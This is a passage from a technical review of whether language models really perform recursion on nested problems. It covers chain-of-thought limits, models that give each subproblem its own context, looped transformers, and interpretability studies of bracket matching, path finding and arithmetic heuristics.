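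In *CombEval* (2026), accuracy on counting problems also fell as nesting increased from one level to four, even for GPT-5.5, but each level added another operation. None of these tests includes the GPT-6 models. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of those models, was almost perfect on the long sums and products in *Sketchpad*, so the best models may now fail at different depths.

### Checks that separate the explanations

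Four checks reveal more than a graph of accuracy against depth:

| Check | Heuristic | Small random errors | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single steps | May have little bearing on the final answer | High, and predicts accuracy on the whole task | High until the limit |
| Location of the first error | Where the cue and the rule disagree | Anywhere, at a steady rate | At the limit |
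| Repeated attempts | Tend to give the same wrong answer | Give different errors and some right answers | All fail |
| Equal length, greater depth | Worse only if the cue becomes less reliable | No change | Worse if layers or memory run out |

*Per-step accuracy* is most useful when researchers separate kinds of mistake. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and asks for both the next move and the resulting position. This shows whether the model chooses the wrong move or chooses the right one but gets the resulting position wrong. *LEAD* also tests each step on its own to see whether the model can perform it without interference from earlier text.

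Even an accurate measure of single steps won't predict the final score if models can recover from mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked their trained model's written reasoning on problems it had answered correctly. The model made about 50 assertions per problem, and 94.6% of them followed from the facts. If every assertion had to be right, only about 6% of attempts would succeed, so most of the errors can't have made the final answer wrong.

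*The first error* provides a check on the fitted error rate. If the rate were a constant 1.3% per step on Claude's task with seven variables, failed attempts should first go wrong at step 16 on average. Chapra and colleagues observed an average of 17.7. This supports a steady error rate much more directly than the shape of the accuracy curve does. The Tower of Hanoi results fail the same check because the first error came earlier in the taller tower.

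*Repeated sampling* works best just before the collapse. A model that solves 36% of ten-disk puzzles because of random errors has a 99% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, whereas a model with a systematic fault will keep failing. When random errors are frequent, the test is much less able to distinguish the two. With one error in every 40 moves, even 25 attempts at eight disks would have only a 4% chance of producing a correct solution. Shojaee and colleagues found that extra attempts didn't help models solve the hardest puzzles, but either frequent random errors or a systematic fault could explain that result.

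*Keeping length equal at different depths* is the hardest check to arrange. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) limits the length of the written working and the depth of recursion separately during training. Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead asked four open-weight models questions of different depths about the same Prolog programs, so the input stayed at about 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. Input length also affected accuracy, since the same models scored 99.1% at depth 0 when the programs were very short.

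This shows that longer inputs can't explain the whole decline. But a deeper query still needs a proof with more steps, and the model could make a mistake at any of them. To isolate depth, the test would also need shallow proofs that branch enough to have as many steps as the deep ones.

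## Does writing out the steps make the reasoning recursive?

Writing out intermediate steps gives a language model more sequential computation than one forward pass allows, enough to evaluate formulas that a single pass probably can't. The extra steps don't make the method recursive, because a chain of thought can also record a count or a search. Models handle deeper problems much better when each subproblem gets its own context, but in most of the experiments showing this, a program or the training examples determined how to split the problem.

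### One more pass for every token

A model with 32 layers takes 32 sequential steps in each forward pass, however long its input is. It then adds the token it just generated to its input and runs again, so writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 32,000 sequential steps. Each written token carries results from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next.

This lets a model reduce a nested formula by one level per line:

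1. ((0 OR (NOT 0)) AND (NOT (1 AND 0)))
2. ((0 OR 1) AND (NOT 0))
3. (1 AND 1)
4. 1

To write each line, the model finds the brackets with no other brackets inside them, replaces them with their values and copies everything else. The nesting outside those brackets doesn't matter, so a fixed number of layers can handle formulas of any depth if the model writes enough lines. Zhiyuan He's locator and replacer did the same job, but an outside program repeated the step.

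The method needs a lot of text. If a formula is a single chain of 100 operators, each line removes only one, so the model has to copy 4,950 operators before it finishes, and it could make a mistake on any of them.

The steps in this transcript go from the inside out, as in recursion, and the unfinished work stays in the text instead of on a stack. But a model could use the same number of tokens to search for a digit that settles the answer or to keep a running count of brackets, so the extra steps don't show which method it used.

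### The most a model can do without its chain

Researchers often erase a chain of thought to see whether the model needed it. If accuracy falls, the task may require sequential work, or this particular model may just be bad at answering immediately. To separate the two, He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's *ceiling* as the highest accuracy that any circuit *C* with a fixed number of steps can reach:

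ceiling = max over *C* of Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)]

Here *x* is a random input from the task and *y*(*x*) is its correct answer. The circuits are those of TC0, the class that limits a single forward pass. They proved three theorems about a transformer that scores *A* with its chain, regardless of how it was trained:

- *Necessity.* If researchers replace the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The loss is therefore at least *A* − ceiling.
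- *Depth.* If a circuit with a fixed number of steps tries to imitate the model's chains, then *A* − ceiling ≤ η. Here η is the average distance between the imitations and the real chains, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- *Locality.* *A* ≤ *D*, where *D* is the best accuracy such a circuit can reach by reading the question and the finished chain. The model answers in one pass after the chain ends, so any longer sequential work must already be in the chain.

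Suppose a model scores 90% on a task where circuits with a fixed number of steps can score at most 20%. Erasing the model's chain of thought must then lower its score by at least 70 percentage points, and any chains such a circuit produces must be at a distance of at least 0.7 from the model's.

These numbers are available only when the ceiling is known. He and colleagues give it for tasks that combine a long list of moves:

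| Moves to combine | Possible results | Accuracy from guessing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps around a clock with 60 hours | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| Any shuffles of five objects | 120 | 1/120 | about 1/60 |
| Even shuffles of five objects | 60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

A circuit can solve the clock task by adding up the steps. For the shuffles in the second row, it can check whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible results. The last two ceilings depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

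The ceiling also depends on which inputs are common. If almost every list has at most three shuffles that move anything, a circuit can pick those out and combine them, so the ceiling for even shuffles rises to nearly 1. For nested formulas, the ceiling is 1 if the settling-digit method can solve all of them. So a researcher who erases a model's chain can't assume the ceiling is low just because the formulas are deep.

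### Erasing and shuffling the chain

Small transformers learned to write the running result after each even shuffle, and they were right every time on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When He and colleagues replaced the running results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks that didn't write running results could track about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

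Some of the failures came more from training than from the ceiling. On a related task with a ceiling of 100%, networks without a chain scored only about 25%. Networks that wrote down only some of the running results stayed at chance, even though in theory they can combine a few shuffles between written results.

The researchers then described the even shuffles to Qwen3 models as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With a chain, the largest model (32 billion weights) was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without one, no model exceeded 3%. But the models did equally badly without a chain on the clock task, which has a ceiling of 1, so these low scores aren't evidence of a ceiling. Theorems about ever-longer inputs also can't explain a failure on four rotations.

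The limit on how much competition mathematics language models can solve without a chain of thought is unknown. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the scores of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the 2024 AIME competition. These models needed their chains, but a different model might solve more of the same problems without one.

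Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. In the final pass, the model seems mostly to look up an answer that the chain already contains. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024, the model got 33% of the problems right, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. The order of the sentences may have been essential while the model was writing them, but shuffling them afterwards can't test this. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although a third or more of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of reordering the tokens. A simpler explanation is that the shuffle destroys the information about which number was the answer.

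Even a clean result on the shuffles concerns sequential work, not recursion, because a list of shuffles has no nested parts.

### Giving each subproblem its own context

In an ordinary chain of thought, everything the model writes stays in one growing text. A function in a computer program, by contrast, receives only its inputs and passes back only its result. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) give language models a similar ability in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. A model can write a *call* containing a subproblem, which pauses the current text and opens a new context with only that subproblem in it. When the model writes a *return*, the new context disappears and its answer goes into the paused text.

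*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses add(square(double(2)), 1) as an example, keeping only the last digit of each result. The contexts form a stack:

| Event | Waiting contexts, oldest first | Context the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | add(square(double(2)), 1) |
| Call | add(…) | square(double(2)) |
| Call | add(…), square(…) | double(2) |
| Return 4 | add(…) | square(double(2)), where double(2) is 4 |
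| Return 6 | None | add(square(double(2)), 1), where square(…) is 6 |
| Return 7 | None | Finished |

While the model works out double(2), it can't see the addition or the square. In a single transcript it could read both.

Separate contexts greatly increase what a model can compute with a limited amount of visible text. The table shows what Yang and colleagues proved for a context of about *S* tokens, with *S* at least as large as the input:

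| Method | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One transcript | All that take about *S* steps, and none that take much more than *S*² |
| Calls nested to a fixed depth | Those that need about *S* units of memory |
| Calls nested to any depth | Those that take a number of steps exponential in *S* |

A model that summarises its work and deletes the original text can match recursive calls of a fixed depth, but no method confined to one context can do better. Deep nesting reduces the text the model has to keep in view, but the model may still have to write an exponential number of tokens, and the stack of waiting contexts may become exponentially tall. As with the looped transformers, the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

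Yang and colleagues also trained such models. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to decide whether a player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. Its training examples came from a program that searches the possible moves exactly. On new positions like those in training, it reproduced the program's whole search 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model that used one transcript. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, it did so 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the one-transcript model.

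In the other experiment, a model with 3 billion weights decided whether a set of logical conditions could all be true at once. It learned to try a value for one variable, call itself on the simpler problem that remained, and try the opposite value if that failed. It scored 98% on easy problems, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, which its training had not included. Qwen3-235B scored 88%, 65% and 51%, and guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-235B had not been trained on the method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate contexts.

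### Longer traces and planted shortcuts

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* makes a fairer comparison. Two identical six-layer transformers learned to evaluate the same expressions from the same steps, one with separate contexts and the other with a single transcript. In one experiment, no training example took more than 595 tokens to write out:

| Length compared with the training limit | Separate contexts | One transcript |
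|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

When training stopped at ten levels of recursion instead, accuracy fell steadily on deeper problems with the single transcript but stayed high with separate contexts.

Untrained position codes could explain much of the difference in the table. These transformers learn a separate code for each position, so a transcript longer than the training limit includes positions whose codes were never trained. A network with separate contexts mostly avoids those positions because each context is short.

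A second experiment avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a value returned deep inside the expression always equalled the final answer. The researchers then broke that link without changing the format of the task. The network with one transcript fell from 100% to 7.0%, and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The network with separate contexts had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, and scored 87.3%. Across six shortcuts, the network with one transcript scored at most 14.7%, while the one with separate contexts scored at least 86.0%.

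So a network can write out every call and return and still get its answer from a heuristic. The paper also proves that a transformer with one transcript can imitate separate contexts with only a few extra layers. The network therefore has the capacity to do better, but the heuristic was easier to learn.

A recursive procedure should give the same answer to a subproblem wherever it appears. The paper proves that if a network learns a rule for whole transcripts that is simpler than any rule that reads only the current subproblem, the network must fail on some familiar subproblem when it appears alone. Researchers could therefore also test a model by taking subproblems it solved within a long chain and asking about each one separately.

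### One level per call

Pretrained models also do better when a program splits a nested problem for them. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the tests of shifted positions, gave eleven open-weight models short lists of functions such as:

- lamp(x) returns x + 2
- door(x) returns lamp(x) + 3
- bell(x) returns door(x) + 1

A model might have to give the value of bell(4), which is 10. The models could write at most eight tokens, so they had no room to work through the steps. Every prompt had the same number of lines, whatever the nesting depth.

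With one call to the model, accuracy was 88% to 100% at depth one but no higher than 15% at depth eight. In the other version, a program queried the model for lamp(4), added the answer to the list, then queried it for door(4), and so on. Eight of the eleven models then scored between 43% and 99% at depth eight. One of them, Mistral-Small-24B, still got 70% right at depth 24, which corresponds to about 98.5% accuracy per call.

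The other three models, all from the OLMo-2 family, stayed at 4% to 6%. They had already dropped to 37% to 59% with two calls, far lower than their accuracy on single functions would suggest. They apparently had trouble using a value that the program had put into the list.

Handling more than one level per call didn't help. Four models could handle two or three levels at once with at least 80% accuracy, but when the program gave them that many per call, they scored 24% to 51% at depth eight. They did better with one level per call because each call was much more reliable, which outweighed the added chances for error from making more calls.

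The experiment shows that the models could do the individual steps, but not how they would handle the whole problem with a chain of thought, since they weren't allowed to write one. Even a correct answer in a single call wouldn't prove recursion, because every function adds a constant and a model could add the constants in any order.

A companion experiment used small transformers trained from scratch to match eight kinds of bracket. Every string had 194 tokens, so greater depth didn't mean greater length. The deepest strings that a network could match at least half the time depended on its training, not on its number of layers:

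| Greatest depth in training | Greatest depth matched in one call |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 |
| 6 | 6 to 9 |
| 8 | 9 to 12 |

These figures cover the 114 of 120 runs whose settings let networks with 2 to 12 layers reliably learn the training depths. Beyond the depths in the table, the networks solved at most 4% of the strings in one call, while splitting the strings into shallower pieces raised the average to at least 98.7%. What these networks had learned limited the depth they could handle, whereas Zhang and colleagues had assumed in their theory that the number of layers sets the limit.

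### Repeating layers instead of writing

A looped transformer gets extra sequential steps without writing anything. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested how much this helps a trained model. The model, also called SanSi, has 1.4 billion weights and runs its 24 layers up to eight times before choosing from a list of answers. They trained it on two kinds of problem with up to eight steps, then tested it on problems with up to 16.

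One kind was a *liar chain*. For example, Omar is honest, Bert vouches for him, and Ben calls Bert a liar. The model had to decide whether the last person tells the truth. With one loop, SanSi was at least 75% accurate at every depth up to three. Two loops extended this to six and four loops to eleven, three steps beyond its training. The other task was to follow an object as five people swapped what they held. On problems with 9 to 16 steps, the scores were:

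| Task | Guessing | SanSi, eight loops | Qwen3.5-4B, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar chain | 50% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Object swaps | 20% | 63.7% | about 34% |

Qwen3.5-4B has three times as many weights and was trained on the same data. Four times as much training raised its score on long liar chains to only 51.5%.

More loops therefore extend the depth a model can reach, but only up to a point. Running SanSi for more than the eight loops used in its training didn't help. The benefit also depended on a base model that had learned to loop during its original training. Adding loops to an ordinary model and giving it the same further training brought no gain on a broader set of questions.

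Neither task shows that the loops carry out recursion. The statements in a liar chain follow one another without nesting. Once a model has found the relevant ones, it can count how many accuse someone of lying, and an even number means the last person tells the truth. The swaps are also a sequence, like the shuffles of five objects. Deeper problems were also longer, though none exceeded 336 tokens.

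### Who is doing the recursion?

These systems differ in what splits the problem and where the unfinished work is kept:

| System | What chooses the subproblems | Where unfinished work is stored |
|---|---|---|
| One level per call | An outside program | In the program |
| Recursive model | The network, after training on worked examples | On a stack kept by a program |
| Ordinary chain of thought | The network | In the transcript |
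| Looped transformer | The network, if it uses subproblems at all | In the hidden states |

A network can still be recursive if it relies on an outside stack. When a programmer writes a recursive function, the computer keeps track of the unfinished calls, but the function is recursive because it specifies how to split the problem and combine the answers. A network that writes its own calls also specifies these steps. In the experiment with lamp, door and bell, however, the program selected which function to evaluate next and passed each result along. The system as a whole worked through the levels in turn, but the network only had to evaluate one function at a time.

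A correct answer is weak evidence that a network has learned to split problems properly. In the Go experiment, the model with one transcript gave the right result 96.9% of the time on familiar kinds of position, but only 81.6% of its attempts also contained a valid search. With separate contexts, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Yang and colleagues replayed each search to check that every move was legal and every conclusion followed from the results below it.

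A valid search is better evidence that the network can carry out a recursive procedure, but it doesn't show that the network chose how to split the problem. The Go program determined which moves to examine and in what order, and the network learned to reproduce those choices. To test whether a network can choose a split itself, researchers could use problems that can be split in several ways, rule out the split used in training, and see whether the network finds another that works.

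## What has been found inside networks that handle nesting?

Researchers have found sound methods inside small networks trained on nested tasks, but each method either works only to a limited depth or has a simpler explanation than recursion. Pretrained language models add the outputs of many components, only some of which are reliable, so a model can give a wrong answer even when some of its components produce the right one.

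### Attention to the open bracket

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings of up to 50 brackets. After each bracket, the network had to list every bracket that could come next. With two kinds of bracket, it made no errors on 93% of strings with 76 to 100 brackets and 59% of strings with 102 to 126.

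In the second layer, one attention head put nearly all its attention on the most recent bracket that was still open. After `([]`, for example, it attended to the round bracket. If no bracket was open, it attended to a special symbol that the researchers had placed at the start of every string.

Without the starting symbol, the attention pattern almost never appeared in networks trained on two kinds of bracket. These networks were still nearly perfect on strings of familiar lengths (40 to 50 symbols), so they must have solved them in some other way. On strings of 76 to 100 symbols, they scored only 15%. The attention pattern was therefore associated with better generalisation.

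The pattern resembles a stack but isn't evidence of one, because the method by Yao and colleagues, which computes depth and then looks up the latest opening bracket at that depth, would send attention to the same place. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the task depends on finding the right symbol and doesn't require recursion. They also only observed the attention, without intervening on it, and *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that many other attention patterns allow nearly perfect predictions.

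Accuracy fell from about 94% at depth 10 to 72% at depth 20. A training string of 50 symbols could have up to 25 levels, so depth 20 may not have been out of distribution.

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), researchers trained a probe to read nesting depth from the hidden states of small transformers, then removed the direction the probe relied on. Accuracy on whole sequences fell to nearly zero. This suggests that the networks use nesting depth, although *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs it.

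Even if the networks need information about nesting depth, the result isn't evidence that they use a stack, because depth is only a count and counters can handle the languages in this experiment.

### A grammar with seven levels

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied artificial grammars whose strings have no brackets to mark where each part begins and ends. Each string starts as one symbol. The grammar replaces it with two or three symbols from the next level, then replaces each of those, and so on until the seventh level, which contains the final text. In the hardest grammars, the text uses only three characters and is usually hundreds of characters long.

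The textbook way to analyse such a string is *dynamic programming*, which analyses each short stretch once, stores the result and combines stored results to analyse longer stretches. Suppose the grammar can turn A into B followed by C. If characters 1 to 3 can form a B, and characters 4 to 6 can form a C, then characters 1 to 6 can form an A. A transformer could do this by storing the B at position 3 and retrieving it at position 6.

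Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks the size of GPT-2 and found signs of both steps. Probes could detect which higher-level symbol each part of the text came from at the position where that part ended. After the researchers subtracted the effect of distance, these end positions also tended to attend to the ends of neighbouring parts, which are the positions a dynamic program would use.

However, one of their comparison networks shows that this attention isn't essential. Each of its heads always took a plain average over a fixed number of recent characters, whatever they were, so it couldn't seek out the end of a part. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar, from the level just above the text to the level just below the starting symbol:

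| Network | Lowest level | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| Fixed averages | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Untrained | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

The network with fixed averages also predicted the next character more accurately than the standard one. The best network, however, had flexible attention based on the distance between characters, so flexibility evidently helps. Neither the probe results nor the attention pattern is enough to show that a network uses dynamic programming, and Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test this by altering hidden states.

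Dynamic programming would count as a recursive procedure if it worked at any depth. These grammars can't test that, because every string has exactly seven levels and each level has its own symbols, so no part ever contains another part of the same type. A network could learn separate rules for each of the seven levels and have no rule for an eighth.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) give the clearest account of a network's complete method in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the top of a branching tree to a chosen endpoint, given a shuffled list of the links between the tree's 16 points. On 15,000 new trees, the network got 99.7% of paths completely right.

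It works backwards from the goal. Suppose the correct path is 1, 4, 7, 9, and the network has written only the 1:

1. The first layer joins each point to its parent, so the position for 9 also holds a 7. It also copies the goal, 9, to the position where the network will write its answer.
2. The second layer finds the link that ends at 9 and copies its parent, 7.
3. The third layer finds the link that ends at 7 and copies 4.
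4. The fourth layer finds the link that ends at 4 and copies 1. The path has now reached the current point, so the next point to write is 4.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only passes on that point, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

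The replacements show that each layer of this network after the first climbs one level, whereas the readings in Zhiyuan He's experiment with logical formulas couldn't establish that each layer resolved one level. The method also has the form of a recursive definition, since the path to a point is the path to its parent plus one more step. But the network has a separate head for each step and only five such heads, so it can't repeat the step indefinitely.

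For longer paths, the network starts the same climb from several points at once. It stores the partial paths at positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins those that overlap. Replacing these stored paths didn't change the predictions for goals up to four steps away and hardly changed them at five steps, but it had a large effect beyond that.

For cases that neither method can solve, the network also has a heuristic that favours points directly below the current one that have further points below them. A tree with 16 points and a very long path has few other branches, so this guess is often right. The score of 99.7% therefore combines a step-by-step method, a parallel version of it and a guess, which a test that reported only accuracy couldn't separate.

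Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the tree's links from the bottom up. They expect the network to use similar methods for other orders, but checked this only informally.

### Closing brackets in pretrained models

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, looked inside seven pretrained models as they completed short lines of Python. A typical prompt ended in `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing brackets. The models represent one, two, three or four closing brackets in a row as a single token, so each answer was one choice. They were at least 99% accurate when the line needed one or two brackets, but many failed at three or four:

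| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

A transformer's final score for each possible token is largely the sum of contributions from its attention heads and neurons. Rai and colleagues measured how much each component raised the scores of the four possible answers. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it raised the right answer's score the most, and as accurate if it was correct on at least 70% of prompts.

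Few components were accurate for more than one number of brackets. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were accurate for one number, six for two numbers and one for all four. Most components promoted wrong answers along with right ones. One CodeLlama neuron promotes a single bracket when its activation is negative and both three and four brackets when it is positive, so it can help the model distinguish one bracket from four, but not three from four.

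The CodeLlama head that was accurate for all four numbers scored almost 100%, compared with an average of 96% for the whole model. This comparison favours the head because the researchers ranked only the four bracket tokens in its output, while the whole model chose from its full vocabulary. Still, the head clearly carried information that the model didn't always use.

Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three brackets from 0% to 100%, and strengthening ten did about the same for four brackets. Other models required strengthening up to 60 heads, and this method never got GPT-2 Small to close four brackets reliably.

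These results are good evidence that the failures came from the balance between components, since the models were not retrained. They fit well with interference between methods, the third way Millière and Rathkopf describe for a capable model to fail. The models also had spare copies of the right information. In Pythia, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%.

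But the experiment can't show that any of these heads follows a general procedure. It used four fixed templates, one for each number of brackets, and varied only the number inside them. The right answer was therefore always one more than the number of times `str` appeared, and it also rose with the length of the prompt. No bracket closed before the end of the prompt, so a head could succeed by counting opening brackets up to four or by recognising the template.

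A prompt such as `print(str(100) + str(200` would be more revealing. It opens three brackets and closes one, so it needs two more, but a head that counted only opening brackets would push the model towards three. Using several kinds of bracket, which must close in a particular order, would make the test harder.

The gains also didn't clearly carry over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama 2's score from 12% to 17% but changed CodeLlama's and Pythia's by less than one percentage point. Most failures on those problems probably have nothing to do with brackets.

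### Nesting in real code

*Refit the Probe* uses real Python functions, which avoids the problem of fixed templates. The researchers trained probes to read bracket depth from Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and Mamba-130M, a recurrent model of similar size. The probes were already 86% and 82% accurate on the input to the first layer. Most code is shallowly nested, so a probe can often be right without much information about the structure.

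The point where probe accuracy levels off is the more useful measure. Accuracy came within one percentage point of its maximum about halfway through Pythia's layers and about five-sixths of the way through Mamba's, so nesting depth can be read earlier in Pythia, the transformer. The experiment did not test whether either model uses depth to choose the next symbol.

For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from their outputs. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* tested models on instructions with 2 to 20 levels of nesting, in unfamiliar grammars supplied in the prompt. Performance fell sharply as depth increased, and at 20 levels one score was 0.5%. The paper attributes this to models losing track of where they are in the nested structure, but a weak grasp of the new grammar could also contribute. Interventions like those of Brinkmann and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations.

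### Arithmetic from many rough rules

A sum of two numbers has no nesting, but it is relevant because nested expressions consist of single operations. A model could work through the levels in the right order and still use heuristics at each step. Studying arithmetic can also show whether a pretrained model needs any unified procedure to get most answers right.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* suggests that language models can do arithmetic without using a general algorithm. The researchers studied Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later layers produced the result. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough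 to preserve most of the performance.

Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a range of input numbers, or to a remainder after division.

Rough rules can identify an exact answer when they overlap. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule raises the score of results from 150 to 180, another raises the score of results that end in 8, and a third raises the score of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 all fit the first two rules, but only 158 also fits the third, so it gets the highest total without any rule subtracting 68 from 226 digit by digit.

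The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons from several of the types relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more, as expected if these neurons work together.

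The account is weaker at explaining errors. The researchers expected fewer relevant neurons on problems the model got wrong, but those problems had more. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower on those problems. This is a much weaker connection between mechanism and error than in the successor network, where the reconstructed method identified numbers with no 0 as the ones the network would get wrong.

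The models also read each number up to about 1,000 as a single token. To add or subtract digit by digit, they would first have to recover the digits, so models that read digits separately might use a different method.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* makes more precise predictions about errors. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a model could convert both to the same unit or combine two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. These cues conflict here because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre.

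A model that used only these two cues would treat "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m" alike, although the right answers differ. If it also took some account of how large each difference was, it would do well when the quantities were far apart and poorly when they were close. The researchers found this pattern in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models.

They also tested how well each account predicted the strength of a model's preference. The table shows how much of the variation each one explained for metric lengths in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights:

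| Basis for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in length | 69% | 2% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

Across all comparisons, the correct rule fits almost as well as the heuristic. The two differ clearly only on close comparisons, because the cues often point to the wrong answer in those cases. Interventions also supported the heuristic, since changing the hidden states along the directions for the number and unit differences moved the answers more than changing them along the directions for the converted lengths.

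### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If a model uses heuristics, changing a problem's format could make it fail by triggering different ones. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 97% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

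But many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Switching off all the other neurons in the later neuron layers left addition and subtraction nearly intact, while switching off only the shared neurons made performance drop rapidly.

The researchers then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

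Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from how strongly the shared neurons respond, not from using a different circuit. The overlap between formats supports this. The copying experiment is weaker evidence because some of these neurons directly raise the score of a particular answer, so copying their activations may insert the correct answer without repairing whatever went wrong earlier.

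On average, only 31% of the neurons responded to exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, although the types overlapped substantially. A model that uses the same neurons across formats may therefore not be using exactly the same rules.

### Which mechanism controls the answer?

Several of these networks contain more than one way to produce an answer, and the input affects which one prevails:

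| Network | More reliable mechanism | Less reliable mechanism | When the less reliable one matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path finder (Brinkmann and colleagues) | Climbs from the goal | Favours points with others below them | On paths too long for climbing and joining |
| Code models (Rai and colleagues) | A few accurate heads | Many components that also raise wrong answers | Mostly at three or four brackets |
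| Some one-layer bracket classifiers (Li and colleagues) | Classifies familiar strings almost perfectly | Checks only the first symbol | On unfamiliar strings |

In the last case, Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. It controlled only networks trained without *weight decay*, a technique that steadily shrinks weights and tends to remove unused mechanisms. Other one-layer networks behaved for part of training as if they followed the same rule.

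A mechanism for nesting can help predict a network's answers even when it doesn't cause them. Li and colleagues identified attention heads that track whether a closing bracket has appeared too early. Networks with such heads usually followed the nested rule on unfamiliar strings, but switching the heads off showed that some types had made the networks less likely to follow it.

It is more useful to ask whether a recursive procedure or a heuristic determines a network's answer to a particular input. Asking which of the two the network has can be misleading. Researchers can choose inputs for which the two mechanisms would give different answers, then strengthen or disable each mechanism and see whether the network's answer changes.

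An explanation that combines several mechanisms can fit almost any pattern of scores after the fact. It becomes testable when it predicts in advance where the network will switch from one mechanism to another. Given the path finder's number of layers, climbing from the goal should stop being sufficient after five steps, and the interventions began to have a large effect just beyond that point.

Rai and colleagues can't yet make such a prediction for their models. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each had one attention head that was accurate for four brackets, and their most reliable heads had similar overall quality. Strengthening those heads raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 0% to about 100% but didn't solve the problem in GPT-2 Small, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

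## When can an explanation of a network's internals be trusted?

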